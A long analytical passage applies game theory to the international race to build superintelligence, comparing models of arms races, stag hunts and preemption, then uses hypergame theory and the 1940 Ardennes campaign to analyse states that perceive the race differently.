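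The thresholds depend only on the ratio W/(1 + C), which is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It measures how bad defeat is on a scale from victory (0 per cent) to catastrophe (100 per cent). Above 57 per cent, the state always races, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 32 and 57 per cent it is in a stag hunt, and below 32 per cent it always restrains itself. A government can therefore leave the prisoner's dilemma by fearing catastrophe more or by fearing defeat less.

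No value of C produces a deadlock. A joint race adds risk without improving either state's chance of winning, so each state always prefers joint restraint. The formulas leave out the benefits of faster progress, which can make a state prefer a joint race. If Trump's September remarks describe a deadlock, making him more afraid of a rogue system might not be enough to change his mind, since he would also have to think that reducing the danger was worth the lost progress.

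### Luck, risk and the lead

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula somebody always builds it, and σ measures luck instead. The thresholds depend heavily on σ. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, C must be 1.59 for a state to hold back when its rival does, and 8.86 for it to hold back when its rival races.

As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the lower threshold approaches 2.33 for evenly matched states, while the upper one grows without limit, because a careful state then has no chance against a racer and its care can no longer prevent a catastrophe. The case for a stag hunt is therefore much more robust than the case for holding back alone. A government with a C of 3 is out of the prisoner's dilemma however small the role of luck, but whether it should hold back while its rival races depends on how large that role is,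 which nobody knows how to measure.

A riskier race makes joint restraint easier to keep, but it makes restraint harder against a rival who races, because in this model a rival who takes more risk also moves faster. The thresholds are 1.21 and 1.70 when the risk is 5 per cent instead of 15, and 0.29 and 3.06 when it is 30 per cent.

The size of the lead matters too. Suppose A leads by 0.3, twice what a racer gains by giving up safety. With σ back at 0.2 and the race risk at 15 per cent, A wins 82 per cent of the time if both choose the same policy. A now holds back against a racing rival if C is above 0.15, but B races even against a rival that holds back, unless C is at least 1.88. At C = 1, therefore, A holds back and B races. A's chance of winning drops to 68 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe is only about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced. Roussel and colleagues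 call this outcome "Subversion".

In this model, a lead is a reason to slow down, though Trump cited the American lead as a reason not to. The leader will probably win anyway, so racing mostly endangers its own victory. But when the leader, A, has very little fear of catastrophe (C = 0.1), it still races if its rival does. A would hold back if B did, but B races whatever A does, so both race even though only B has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma.

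### If holding back means stopping

A real moratorium might stop all work on superintelligence. Suppose that a state that stops cannot win, and that if both stop, they keep a balance of power halfway between victory and defeat. If B races, A now gets −0.15C by stopping and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. The loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so A races however large C is. If B stops, A still prefers to stop once C is above 2.33. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt remain, but there is no longer a region in which a state holds back alone.

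*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that defeat is as bad as victory is good. It finds that the game becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom is above 1/(1 + *d*), where doom is *d* times as bad as victory is good. The threshold is 10 per cent for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues produces the same two games, even though restraint in it means steady development and a restrained country can still come first. Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival one time in four. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to three quarters. Because being first is worth 8 more than being second, the extra one-quarter chance is worth 2. If the shared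 harm from a rushed AGI is 1, the country gains by accelerating, and the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, the country loses by accelerating alone, and they are in a stag hunt.

Once one country has accelerated, the size of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect the other's choice. Both countries bear the full loss as soon as either one accelerates, so the second still gains 2 by joining in, and would even if the loss were 300. Abraham and colleagues note that the strategies could change if a second racer made the catastrophe more likely, as it does in the first version of the shared-suicide game.

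They also let the countries choose a pace and keep it over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. This makes steady development more attractive if it yields more than racing until AGI arrives. With a shared cost of 1 in the example above, suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Joint restraint is stable if a round of steady development yields just over 0.11 more than a round of racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, steady development must yield more than 1 extra. So a government that thinks AGI is close can be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that fears AGI just as much but thinks it is distant is not.

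### The argument from the prize

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the game is a stag hunt without estimating how likely a loss of control is. They argue that a system could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities advanced so fast that other states had no time to respond. This is also the situation in which methods of control are most likely to fail. Someone who believes such an advantage is possible should therefore expect a catastrophe to be both more likely and more severe. In Roussel's model, W cannot exceed 1, but C has no upper limit.

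They add that victory might be worth less to a democracy than it looks. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far easier. The difference in value between victory and defeat is then smaller, which moves the state further from the prisoner's dilemma.

Their payoff table needs a correction. As printed, it gives a state 2 for holding back while its rival races and 0 for racing while its rival holds back, which would make holding back the best move in every case. That contradicts their definition, in which a state should race if its rival does. Swapping the two numbers gives 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival also holds back is above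 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

The required level of trust is this low because the table gives joint restraint a payoff of 10. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer joint restraint. But if that payoff is 3, their table is the same as the earlier stag hunt, which requires 50 per cent trust, and that is a lot to expect of Washington or Beijing.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs assumed by proponents of racing, a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. They then cut the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because they argue that racing worsens dangers such as AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls the system, and a war to stop a rival from finishing. This change alone makes a joint race worse for both states but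 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, since a state whose rival races still gets more by racing (1) than by holding back (0).

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second change is to cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as joint restraint. The leader may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, because rivals can steal its models, copy their behaviour, sabotage its projects or bomb its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, since it is as good as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two powers end up sabotaging each other although cooperation would bring more growth.

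Their argument seems stronger than their numbers. A single reckless project can cause a takeover or provoke an attack, so the dangers that made a joint race worse should also make racing alone worse. If the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, the table becomes a stag hunt. Roussel's model also shows how far the argument about the prize holds. When the loser keeps enough that W is below 0.57, two evenly matched states have a reason to match each other's restraint even at C = 0.

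Rendall and colleagues, who include both of these writers, distinguish three dangers: a racing state may lose to its rival, set off a war, or lose control of what it builds. States know the first two from earlier arms races. The danger of losing to the rival is a reason both to race and to hold back, since fear of losing is the usual reason for joining a race.

### Why a greater danger might not deter

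*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In the paper's model, two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes most or all of the value. Tan asks at what point a player would rather deploy than let the other do it.

V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it works safely, I is the cost of deploying it and D is the damage a catastrophe does to each player. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys gets πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player who waits gets −(1 − π)D, because the catastrophe hits both. The D term is the same in both expressions, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice, and deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π.

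If I is 10, π is 0.8 and D is 100, a player will deploy once V passes 12.5. But until V reaches 37.5, it expects a net loss from deploying, counting its own share of the catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 30, a player expects to lose 6 by deploying and 20 by letting the rival deploy, so it deploys. If D rises to 1,000, the top of the region rises to 262.5 but the bottom stays at 12.5, so the greater danger does not delay deployment.

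Nuclear deterrence works differently because two rival states avoid war if neither launches a first strike. The harm of a war is then a reason only against striking, so a more destructive war deters more. In Tan's AGI race, waiting does not give a player this safety.

Fear can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, it has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This equals D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With I still at 10, D at 100 and the player's own π at 0.8, a player that puts its rival's π at 0.75 will now deploy once V exceeds 6.25. If D is 200, it will deploy however small V is. Tan attributes this reasoning to the heads of American AI companies, who justify their haste by their rivals' carelessness, and concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that people survive, could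 make the race faster.

### What separates Tan from Roussel

Tan says his model differs from the RAND model because RAND's countries choose before a race begins, while his players are already in one. That is true, but in both models the danger cancels out of a state's decision if its rival is certain to race. The models differ on whether the rival could still hold back.

A small change to Tan's example stops the danger from cancelling out. If A waits, B now deploys only with probability *r*, and otherwise nothing happens and both get 0. With V at 30 and D at 100, A expects to lose 6 by deploying and 20*r* by waiting, so it should wait if *r* is below 0.3. With D at 1,000, it expects to lose 186 by deploying and 200*r* by waiting, so it should wait if *r* is below 0.93. A greater danger again lets a state hold back with less trust in its rival.

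Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what, which is the case Tan's result depends on. They consider this case unrealistic because a state that holds back gives its rival less reason to race and can also bargain with it or threaten it.

The other difference is whether a state's own choice changes the risk. In Tan's game, a player who waits does not change the probability of catastrophe. In Roussel's model, a careful state might win, which would avert the catastrophe. Even against a rival that is certain to race, a state's care lowers the risk from 15 to about 10 per cent when σ is 0.2. This benefit disappears as luck is removed from the model, and the danger then cancels out, as it does in Tan's game.

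The disagreement therefore depends on an engineering question, which is whether a careful project can overtake a reckless one. This might happen if, for example, the reckless project wastes months on systems that do not work. A frightened state would then have a reason to hold back even if its rival does not. But if the first to sprint always wins, the frightened state can only hope that its rival will stop too.

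A race already under way can also stop. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two firms are already competing and either can stop at any time. The danger depends on how far each firm has developed the technology, so a firm that stops no longer adds to it. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, both an immediate stop and a race to disaster are equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms will very probably not race forever. The model concerns companies and requires each to learn reliably that the other has stopped, but it shows that a race already under way does not by itself lead to Tan's conclusion.

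Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the leader had to post collateral of twice D and would lose it by deploying an unsafe system, it would wait as long as society would want. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and it is also unclear who would hold the money between two great powers. Sharing the prize looks more practical. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would have the same effect. This is another way to make defeat less frightening, but it works only if the winner keeps its promise.

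### Evidence that the fear is growing

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the region where restraint is rational. They cite the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the new government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

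This shows that more people are worried, but it is weaker evidence about governments. One of the official steps on the list is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Bletchley signatories did not promise to limit development, and a government can set up a safety institute while racing as fast as it can.

The model also assumes that both states hold the same C, but states that disagreed about C could be playing different games. Roussel and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work. Their polls do not measure C, because C compares catastrophe with defeat and the pollsters asked only about the danger of AI. An American who is terrified of superintelligence may be almost as terrified of living under Chinese rule, and a state with those fears would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

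## Hypergames: how to model players who see different games

Suppose states A and B disagree about C, the cost of a catastrophe in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A puts it at 0.5 and B at 1.5. If they are evenly matched and σ is 0.2, A ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and B ranks them as in a stag hunt. If each state knows the other's ranking, a single table can still represent the situation, with A's payoffs taken from the prisoner's dilemma and B's from the stag hunt. But if each assumes the other shares its ranking, each has its own table, and neither table is enough to predict what both states will do.

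In 1977, Peter Bennett proposed the hypergame, a model in which each player has its own perceived game. He analysed these games together. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes how researchers first used the idea to explain past military conflicts, in which one side's choice looked foolish until the researchers reconstructed the game that side thought it was playing.

### What can differ between the tables

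Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write a hypergame as

H = (N, {G_i}).

N is the set of actual players, and G_i is the game as player *i* perceives it. Each G_i has three parts: the players that *i* thinks are taking part, the moves that *i* thinks each of them has, and how *i* thinks each of them ranks the outcomes. A player may overlook a participant, overlook a move, or imagine a move that does not exist. Even a player that knows every move may misjudge what its rival wants. Rankings are enough for most hypergames, so the analyst need not put a number on how much worse one outcome is than another.

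Sasaki and Kijima (2012), in *Hypergames and Bayesian Games*, say that player A misperceives player B when A's idea of B's moves or preferences differs from B's own. By this definition, two players who make the same mistake about the world do not misperceive each other. For example, two generals who both wrongly believe that a bridge will bear a tank are still playing the same game.

### From one shared game to several layers of belief

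An ordinary game is a level-0 hypergame. It has one table, which is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that every other player knows it, and so on.

In a first-level hypergame, the players have different tables, but each believes that its own is common knowledge. The players therefore cannot tell the hypergame from an ordinary game, and only an outside analyst sees both tables.

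In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the tables differ. That player has its own table and a possibly mistaken view of its rival's. The rival may still think there is only one table. The full two-player model has four tables, because each player has a view of its own game and a view of the other's.

At the third level, at least one player knows that another player knows. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis on software for solving hypergames, gives the D-Day landings of 1944 as an example. The Allies bought maps of the Calais region and let the Germans find out. In the model, Germany expects the invasion at Calais, takes Normandy for a feint, and thinks that the Allies believe the feint has worked. The Allies know all this and land in Normandy. Modelling this situation takes eight tables. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level, partly because experiments suggest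 that people seldom reason deeper.

### Solving a hypergame

At the first level the procedure has four steps.

1. Solve each perceived game separately, as if it were an ordinary game.
2. From each solution, keep only the move of the player who holds that table.
3. Combine these moves to get the outcome.
4. Compare the outcome with what each player expected.

Sasaki and Kijima use an example in which player A sees a prisoner's dilemma and player B sees Chicken. Each can push or yield. The table below ranks the outcomes for each player from 1 (least favourite) to 4 (favourite), with A's number first.

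| Outcome | In A's perceived game | In B's perceived game |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A pushes | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Only B pushes | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both push | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In A's game, pushing is the dominant move for both players, so A pushes and expects B to push too. B's game has two equilibria, and in each of them one player pushes while the other yields, so B's move depends on which equilibrium it expects.

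If B expects A to yield, B pushes. Both players then push, as A expected, and B gets its worst outcome instead of its best. If B expects A to push, B yields. B is then right about A, but A is puzzled, because in A's table B always does better by pushing. A gets a 4 instead of the 2 it expected, so a mistaken table does not always hurt the player who holds it.

Sasaki and Kijima call both outcomes hyper Nash equilibria, meaning that each player's move belongs to some Nash equilibrium of the game that player perceives. Despite the name, such an outcome may not be stable. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) points out that moves chosen from different conjectured games need not form an equilibrium together, and that the players can end up worse off than they predicted. When both push, for example, B would switch to yielding as soon as it saw that A had pushed.

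At the second level, the player who knows about the difference first solves its rival's table to predict the rival's move, then finds the best reply in its own table.

### Strategic surprise, and mistakes that survive

Trencsenyi and colleagues use "strategic surprise" for unexpected outcomes that arise because the players perceive different games. Kovach and colleagues use it only for an outcome that is missing from a player's perceived game. By this narrower definition, B suffers no strategic surprise when both push, because that outcome was in its table with a 1 beside it, even though B thought it unlikely. The narrower definition seems more useful, because a player can insure against a result it thinks unlikely but not against one it has never listed.

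An outcome is stable for a player if that player would not choose to move away from it, and a player cannot choose to move away from an outcome it is unaware of. Kovach and colleagues therefore count an unknown outcome as stable for the player who is unaware of it, which is how a successful ambush can be an equilibrium.

Players sometimes learn nothing from an outcome. Another of Sasaki and Kijima's examples has two possible meeting points, one worth 3 to each player and one worth 2. A thinks that both are equilibria. B thinks that either player could gain by leaving the better one, so B always chooses the one worth 2. If A does the same, each gets what it expected, and A never learns that B has a fourth move that is missing from A's table. If A chooses the one worth 3, they fail to meet and both get 0.

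The outcome worth 2 is a Nash equilibrium in both perceived games, which Sasaki and Kijima call a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) explains that this outcome can last through any number of rounds because each player does what the other expects, so neither has a reason to revise its view of the game. A long and peaceful routine is therefore poor evidence that two sides understand each other.

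The earlier example, in which A pushes and B yields, is an in-between case: neither wants to change its own move, but A keeps expecting B to change. Kovach and colleagues report that Gharesifard and Cortés call this an "inconsistent equilibrium". Each further round in which B yields is evidence against A's table, though A may not be willing to treat it that way.

### The fall of France

In 1940 France had the fortified Maginot Line in the south and expected that Germany might instead attack through Belgium in the north. It disregarded the Ardennes, where the terrain was difficult, and the decisive German attack came there. Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed the campaign as a hypergame in 1979, and *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) reconstructs their tables. This is the game as Germany saw it, with Germany's number first.

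| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The numbers in each cell add up to 5 because Bennett and Dando assumed that whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other. Germany's favourite outcome is an attack through the Ardennes while the French are in the north, followed by a northern attack while the French are at the Maginot Line. Its least favourite is an assault on a reinforced Maginot Line.

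The game France sees has only the four cells at the top left. In those cells, Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does (4 rather than 1, or 3 rather than 2). France's best reply is to send its army north, which gives it 2 rather than 1. Brumley reports that Bennett and Dando thought nobody could fault this plan as a response to the game the French believed they were playing.

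Suppose first that Germany had not known about the gap in the French table. It would have solved the full nine-cell game, in which the only equilibrium is for Germany to attack in the north and France to guard the Ardennes. France, using its four-cell table, would have gone north. The armies would have met where the French command expected, and it would have taken this as proof of its judgement. A first-level hypergame therefore gives the wrong result.

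At the second level, Germany knows the French table. It solves that table, predicts that the French will go north, and looks at the middle column of its own table. The three attacks there are worth 2, 3 and 5, so Germany goes through the Ardennes. France gets 0, in a cell missing from its own table. If France had seen all nine cells, it could have expected 2 from the equilibrium, the same as it expected from its own plan.

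Laing published early criticism of the model, and Bennett and Dando (1979) replied the same year in *The Ardennes Revisited*.

### Working back from the outcome to the beliefs

Bennett and Dando worked out what would happen from the two sides' beliefs. Trencsenyi works backwards, using a computer to search for beliefs that would make what happened reasonable, a procedure he calls hypergame rationalisation. The program takes the full game and the moves the players actually made, lists every perceived game that contains those moves, and discards the ones that fail an equilibrium test.

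The strong version of the test requires the actual outcome to be a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. The weak version requires only that each player's own move belong to some equilibrium of that player's perceived game. Trencsenyi uses the weak version because the Ardennes attack is missing from the French game and so cannot pass the strong one. He keeps Bennett and Dando's payoffs and the French table fixed, and searches for the moves Germany might have expected from France.

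The program finds one answer, in which Germany expects France to consider only the move north. This is easy to check by hand if Germany considers all three of its own attacks. Suppose Germany thinks that France is choosing between the north and the Maginot Line. If France goes north, Germany prefers to attack through the Ardennes. But then France would prefer the Maginot Line, Germany would switch to the north, and France would follow it there, so no pair of moves is an equilibrium. If Germany thinks that France might counter-attack in the Ardennes, Germany attacks in the north instead in every equilibrium.

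So the French oversight justified the German attack only if Germany was also confident about where the French army would go. Bennett and Dando assumed that Germany had intelligence about the French plan, but a German officer could have predicted the same move by solving the French table. The result fits both explanations.

How confident did Germany have to be? Kovach and colleagues describe a method by Russell Vane, who also applied it to this campaign, that allows for the fear that a rival will see through a plan. If a plan earns E when the rival behaves as expected, W when the rival finds the best counter-move, and *g* is the feared probability of the latter, the plan is worth

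E − (E − W)*g*.

For the Ardennes attack, E is 5 and W is 2, which gives 5 − 3*g*. A northern attack is worth 3 either way. If we treat the ranks as real amounts, which is a generous assumption, the Ardennes is the better choice as long as Germany thinks the chance of a French counter-attack there is below two thirds.

### Bayesian games and misread moves

Game theorists had a way to handle incomplete knowledge ten years before Bennett. In 1967 John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games, in which each player has one of several possible types. A type is a set of preferences together with beliefs about the other players. Each player knows its own type but not its rival's. All players know the list of possible types, and in the standard version they also start from the same probabilities, called a common prior. In the game by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, the possible types are normal and bad, and each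 side is unsure which the other is. A player who thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to be normal has still allowed for a bad one, whereas a player in a simple hypergame gives the true situation zero probability.

Imperfect monitoring is a different problem, in which the players agree about the game but cannot see each other's moves clearly. A French scout who mistook a northern attack for a southern one would have made this kind of error. Better photographs can correct a misread move, but even an accurate count of a rival's tanks does not reveal what the rival wants them for.

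Sasaki and Kijima prove that anyone can rewrite a hypergame as a Bayesian game, which suggests that Bennett's invention may be unnecessary. Their method removes the differences one kind at a time:

- If A does not know that some player exists, they add that player to A's game with a single move, "non-participation".
- If A does not know about a move, they add the move to A's game and make it infinitely bad for whoever uses it.
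- Only differences in preferences now remain, and they turn each perceived game into a type.

In the example with the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, each player has two possible types, a prisoner's dilemma type and a Chicken type, and each type is certain that its opponent is of the same type. The real A is the prisoner's dilemma type and the real B is the Chicken type. The moves these two make in the equilibria of the Bayesian game are exactly the hyper Nash equilibria of the original hypergame.

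This result is sound, but the rewritten game is an unusual Bayesian game. The true combination of types has probability 1, but both players assign it probability 0, so they cannot share a common prior. *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026) notes that deliberate deception also breaks the common-prior assumption. *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information* (Teneketzis and Castanon, 1987) had already found that games in which each player has a different model do not behave like the corresponding Bayesian games.

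Sasaki and Kijima defend the hypergame as simpler than a Bayesian game, because the analyst need not say what imaginary types would do. In their example with the two meeting points, one Bayesian version has 48 equilibria that lead to only three different outcomes, since types that never get to play can do anything. They also argue that existing Bayesian concepts have no equivalent of the stable hyper Nash equilibrium, in which players see nothing that contradicts their false pictures of the game.

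Their most interesting reply concerns moves that a player has never thought of. The Bayesian version treats such a move as one that the player has considered and dismissed as ruinous. This makes no difference until someone uses the move. It may matter then, because a player who had never thought of the move has to work out its value from scratch. A hypergame doesn't distinguish between the two cases, since it leaves the move out of the player's table in both. In the best-known hypergame, France had dismissed the Ardennes as impassable, so the Bayesian treatment fits it rather well.

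Brumley reports that Bennett also objected that real players are not Bayesian, because they do not work out probabilities for what their opponents want. That is often true, but few of them solve for Nash equilibria either. It seems better to choose between the models by how sure the players are. A simple hypergame, with its two tables, describes a government that is certain of its rival's aims and wrong about them. If the government is only 80 per cent sure, the model needs probabilities, because a simple hypergame would make the government look more stubborn than it is.

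### Fitting the beliefs after the event

A more serious worry is that an analyst who knows how a conflict ended can always invent beliefs for the players that lead to that outcome. Kovach and colleagues observe that past conflicts are easier to analyse because the "fog of war" has cleared and the outcome is known. They mean this as an advantage, but knowing the outcome also makes it easier to pick tables that reproduce it.

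Trencsenyi's other example shows how many explanations may fit a single outcome. He asks what could lead two players to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and allows each player to be selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative. His cooperative player likes mutual cooperation best and exploiting the other player second best, as in a stag hunt. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in four perceived games, where a player is altruistic or cooperative and believes the other player is altruistic or cooperative too. Each player may perceive any of these four games, so 16 second-level hypergames explain the same outcome.

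Rival analysts have also explained the fall of France with different tables. Brumley reproduces a 1984 version by Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, in which France has no counter-attack in the Ardennes. In its German table, France's worst outcome is a northern attack while the French army sits at the Maginot Line. In Bennett and Dando's, it is an Ardennes attack while the army is in the north. The two versions disagree about what France had most reason to fear, yet both produce the historical result. (Fraser and Hipel's also allows a second equilibrium, in which Germany comes through the Ardennes while France defends the Maginot Line.)

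The charge does not hold against every hypergame, because an analyst who fixes enough assumptions in advance can fail to find an explanation. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma are selfish, believe each other to be selfish and see both moves, no perceived game makes cooperation an equilibrium. Trencsenyi found a single answer for Germany only because he had already fixed the payoffs and the French table. The credibility of that answer depends on the evidence for what he fixed, and the best evidence is what the players wrote or said before they knew the result. When a conflict is still going on, analysts have no known outcome to fit their models to. Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, offered several simple models, instead of one, of the arms race then under way.

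## Outcomes when one state sees an arms race and the other does not

While a conflict is still going on, an analyst can work out what two states will do from what each believes. Roussel and colleagues leave unequal beliefs about C to future work, and Abraham and colleagues list "differing perceptions" among the things missing from their RAND model. The results below come from a new calculation that puts different values of C into the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.

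As in the earlier example, the two states are evenly matched, W is 1 and σ is 0.2. Only C changes. When C is 0.5, a state sees an arms race, which here means a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 1.5, it sees a stag hunt, and when C is 3, a shared-suicide game. If it also assumes its rival has the same C, it perceives one of these three games, with A's payoff listed first.

| Outcome | Arms race (C = 0.5) | Stag hunt (C = 1.5) | Shared suicide (C = 3) |
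|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Only A races | 0.53, 0.27 | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.27, 0.02 |
| Only B races | 0.27, 0.53 | 0.17, 0.42 | 0.02, 0.27 |
| Both race | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.03, −0.03 |

A does best by racing whatever B does in the arms race, matching B in the stag hunt, and holding back whatever B does in the shared-suicide game. These are the usual best replies for each game, but some are only slightly better than the alternative. In the stag hunt, for example, A gains only 0.03 by racing when B races.

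### The six pairings

The next table gives the result of each pairing and the chance of a catastrophe. A lone racer beats a careful rival 68 per cent of the time and then loses control in 15 per cent of those cases, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 10 per cent. If both race, a reckless state is certain to win and the chance of a catastrophe is 15 per cent. The table is based on the assumption that a stag hunter trusts a rival it believes to be another stag hunter.

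| A sees | B sees | Each assumes the other agrees | Each knows the other's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Arms race | Both race, 15% | Both race, 15% |
| Arms race | Stag hunt | Only A races, 10% | Both race, 15% |
| Arms race | Shared suicide | Only A races, 10% | Only A races, 10% |
| Stag hunt | Stag hunt | Both restrain, 0% | Both restrain, 0% |
| Stag hunt | Shared suicide | Both restrain, 0% | Both restrain, 0% |
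| Shared suicide | Shared suicide | Both restrain, 0% | Both restrain, 0% |

Knowing how the other state sees the game changes the outcome in only one row, and makes it worse. When A sees an arms race and B a stag hunt, B at first expects A to hold back, so B holds back too. But A races, and B gets a payoff of 0.17 instead of the 0.50 it expected. If B then learns what A thinks, its best reply is to race. Racing raises B's chance of winning from 32 to 50 per cent and its payoff to 0.20, but it also increases the risk of catastrophe by half.

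B's discovery lowers A's payoff from 0.53 to 0.35, a loss much larger than B's gain. A therefore has a motive to keep B ignorant, for example by publicly describing the contest as a stag hunt. It does not matter whether A knows B's view, because A races either way.

If B sees the game as shared suicide, it holds back even when it knows that A will race. This outcome is worth only 0.02 to B, but racing too would be worth less.

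Learning how its rival sees the game can also help a state without changing the table. A state that sees a stag hunt and assumes its rival does too has to trust the rival to hold back. If it learns that the rival sees shared suicide, it no longer needs that trust, because holding back is the rival's dominant move.

This model does not cover a state that sees a deadlock, as Trump's September remarks suggest he does. Such a state would race in every row, like a state in a prisoner's dilemma.

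### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The rise from 10 to 15 per cent depends on the assumption that a careful state can still beat a reckless one and so prevent a catastrophe. In the RAND model, a second racing state adds no danger, so if B discovers A's view and joins the race, that changes only who is likely to come first.

The same holds in a newer model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. If the firms start level and A races, the frontier moves at full speed whether or not B follows, so B's failure to see the race doesn't reduce the risk.

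The three views of the race reappear in this model, which Fudenberg and Koh think might also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. One of their arguments for restraint is that a firm can pause on its own and benefit from its rival's motive to avoid disaster. But a rival that sees little risk has little such motive, so a worried firm cannot count on this benefit.

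Their formulas also show how firms that disagree about risk can disagree about whether a pause is desirable. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and a joint race at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year. Starting from the edge of what is safe, the firms do better by keeping pace with safety research only if the race carries an effective risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year. If one firm puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 8, the first is in a deadlock and prefers the joint race, while the second prefers that both keep pace with safety research.

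Luck also affects the outcomes. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lone racer wins more often and brings a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, closer to the 15 per cent of a joint race. The pairings still work the same way, but a state must be more fearful to fall in a given row.

### Two states that agree and race anyway

Suppose instead that both states see a stag hunt, but each believes the other sees an arms race. Each therefore expects the other to race, and its best reply is to race as well. The risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent, and each state gets a payoff of 0.20 instead of the 0.50 it could have had. Neither wanted a race, but each sees the other race, as it had feared.

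A stag hunter with a C of 1.5 does better by holding back if it is at least about 30 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. This is true even if it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its rival sees an arms race, provided that a rival that doesn't see one is certain to hold back.

That proviso is hard to meet. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to see an arms race or a stag hunt. If B were certain that A would hold back on seeing a stag hunt, B would be 50 per cent sure of A's restraint and would hold back too. But if B thinks that an A that sees a stag hunt has an even chance of distrusting B and racing, B is only 25 per cent sure of A's restraint, and it races. The required trust also depends heavily on luck. When C is 2, a state needs to be only 6 per cent sure of its rival's restraint if σ is 0.2, but 79 per cent sure if σ is 0.1.

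Rendall and colleagues think the United States could make such a mistake about China. In their view, China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but an American race could provoke it to do so. Given the numbers above, a China playing a stag hunt would race if it saw the United States racing, even if it had not planned to.

### Different mistakes need different cures

A state can be wrong about its rival's view of the danger, or the two states can disagree about the danger itself. Either problem can end with both states racing and a 15 per cent risk, so an observer could easily mistake one problem for the other.

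Information about the rival solves the first problem. If two states both see a stag hunt, and each learns this about the other and knows that the other has learned it too, both can hold back. The risk then falls from 15 per cent to zero, without either state changing its mind about AI. Information also works if B sees a stag hunt and wrongly thinks that A sees an arms race, but A actually sees shared suicide. B races alone until it learns A's view, and then stops.

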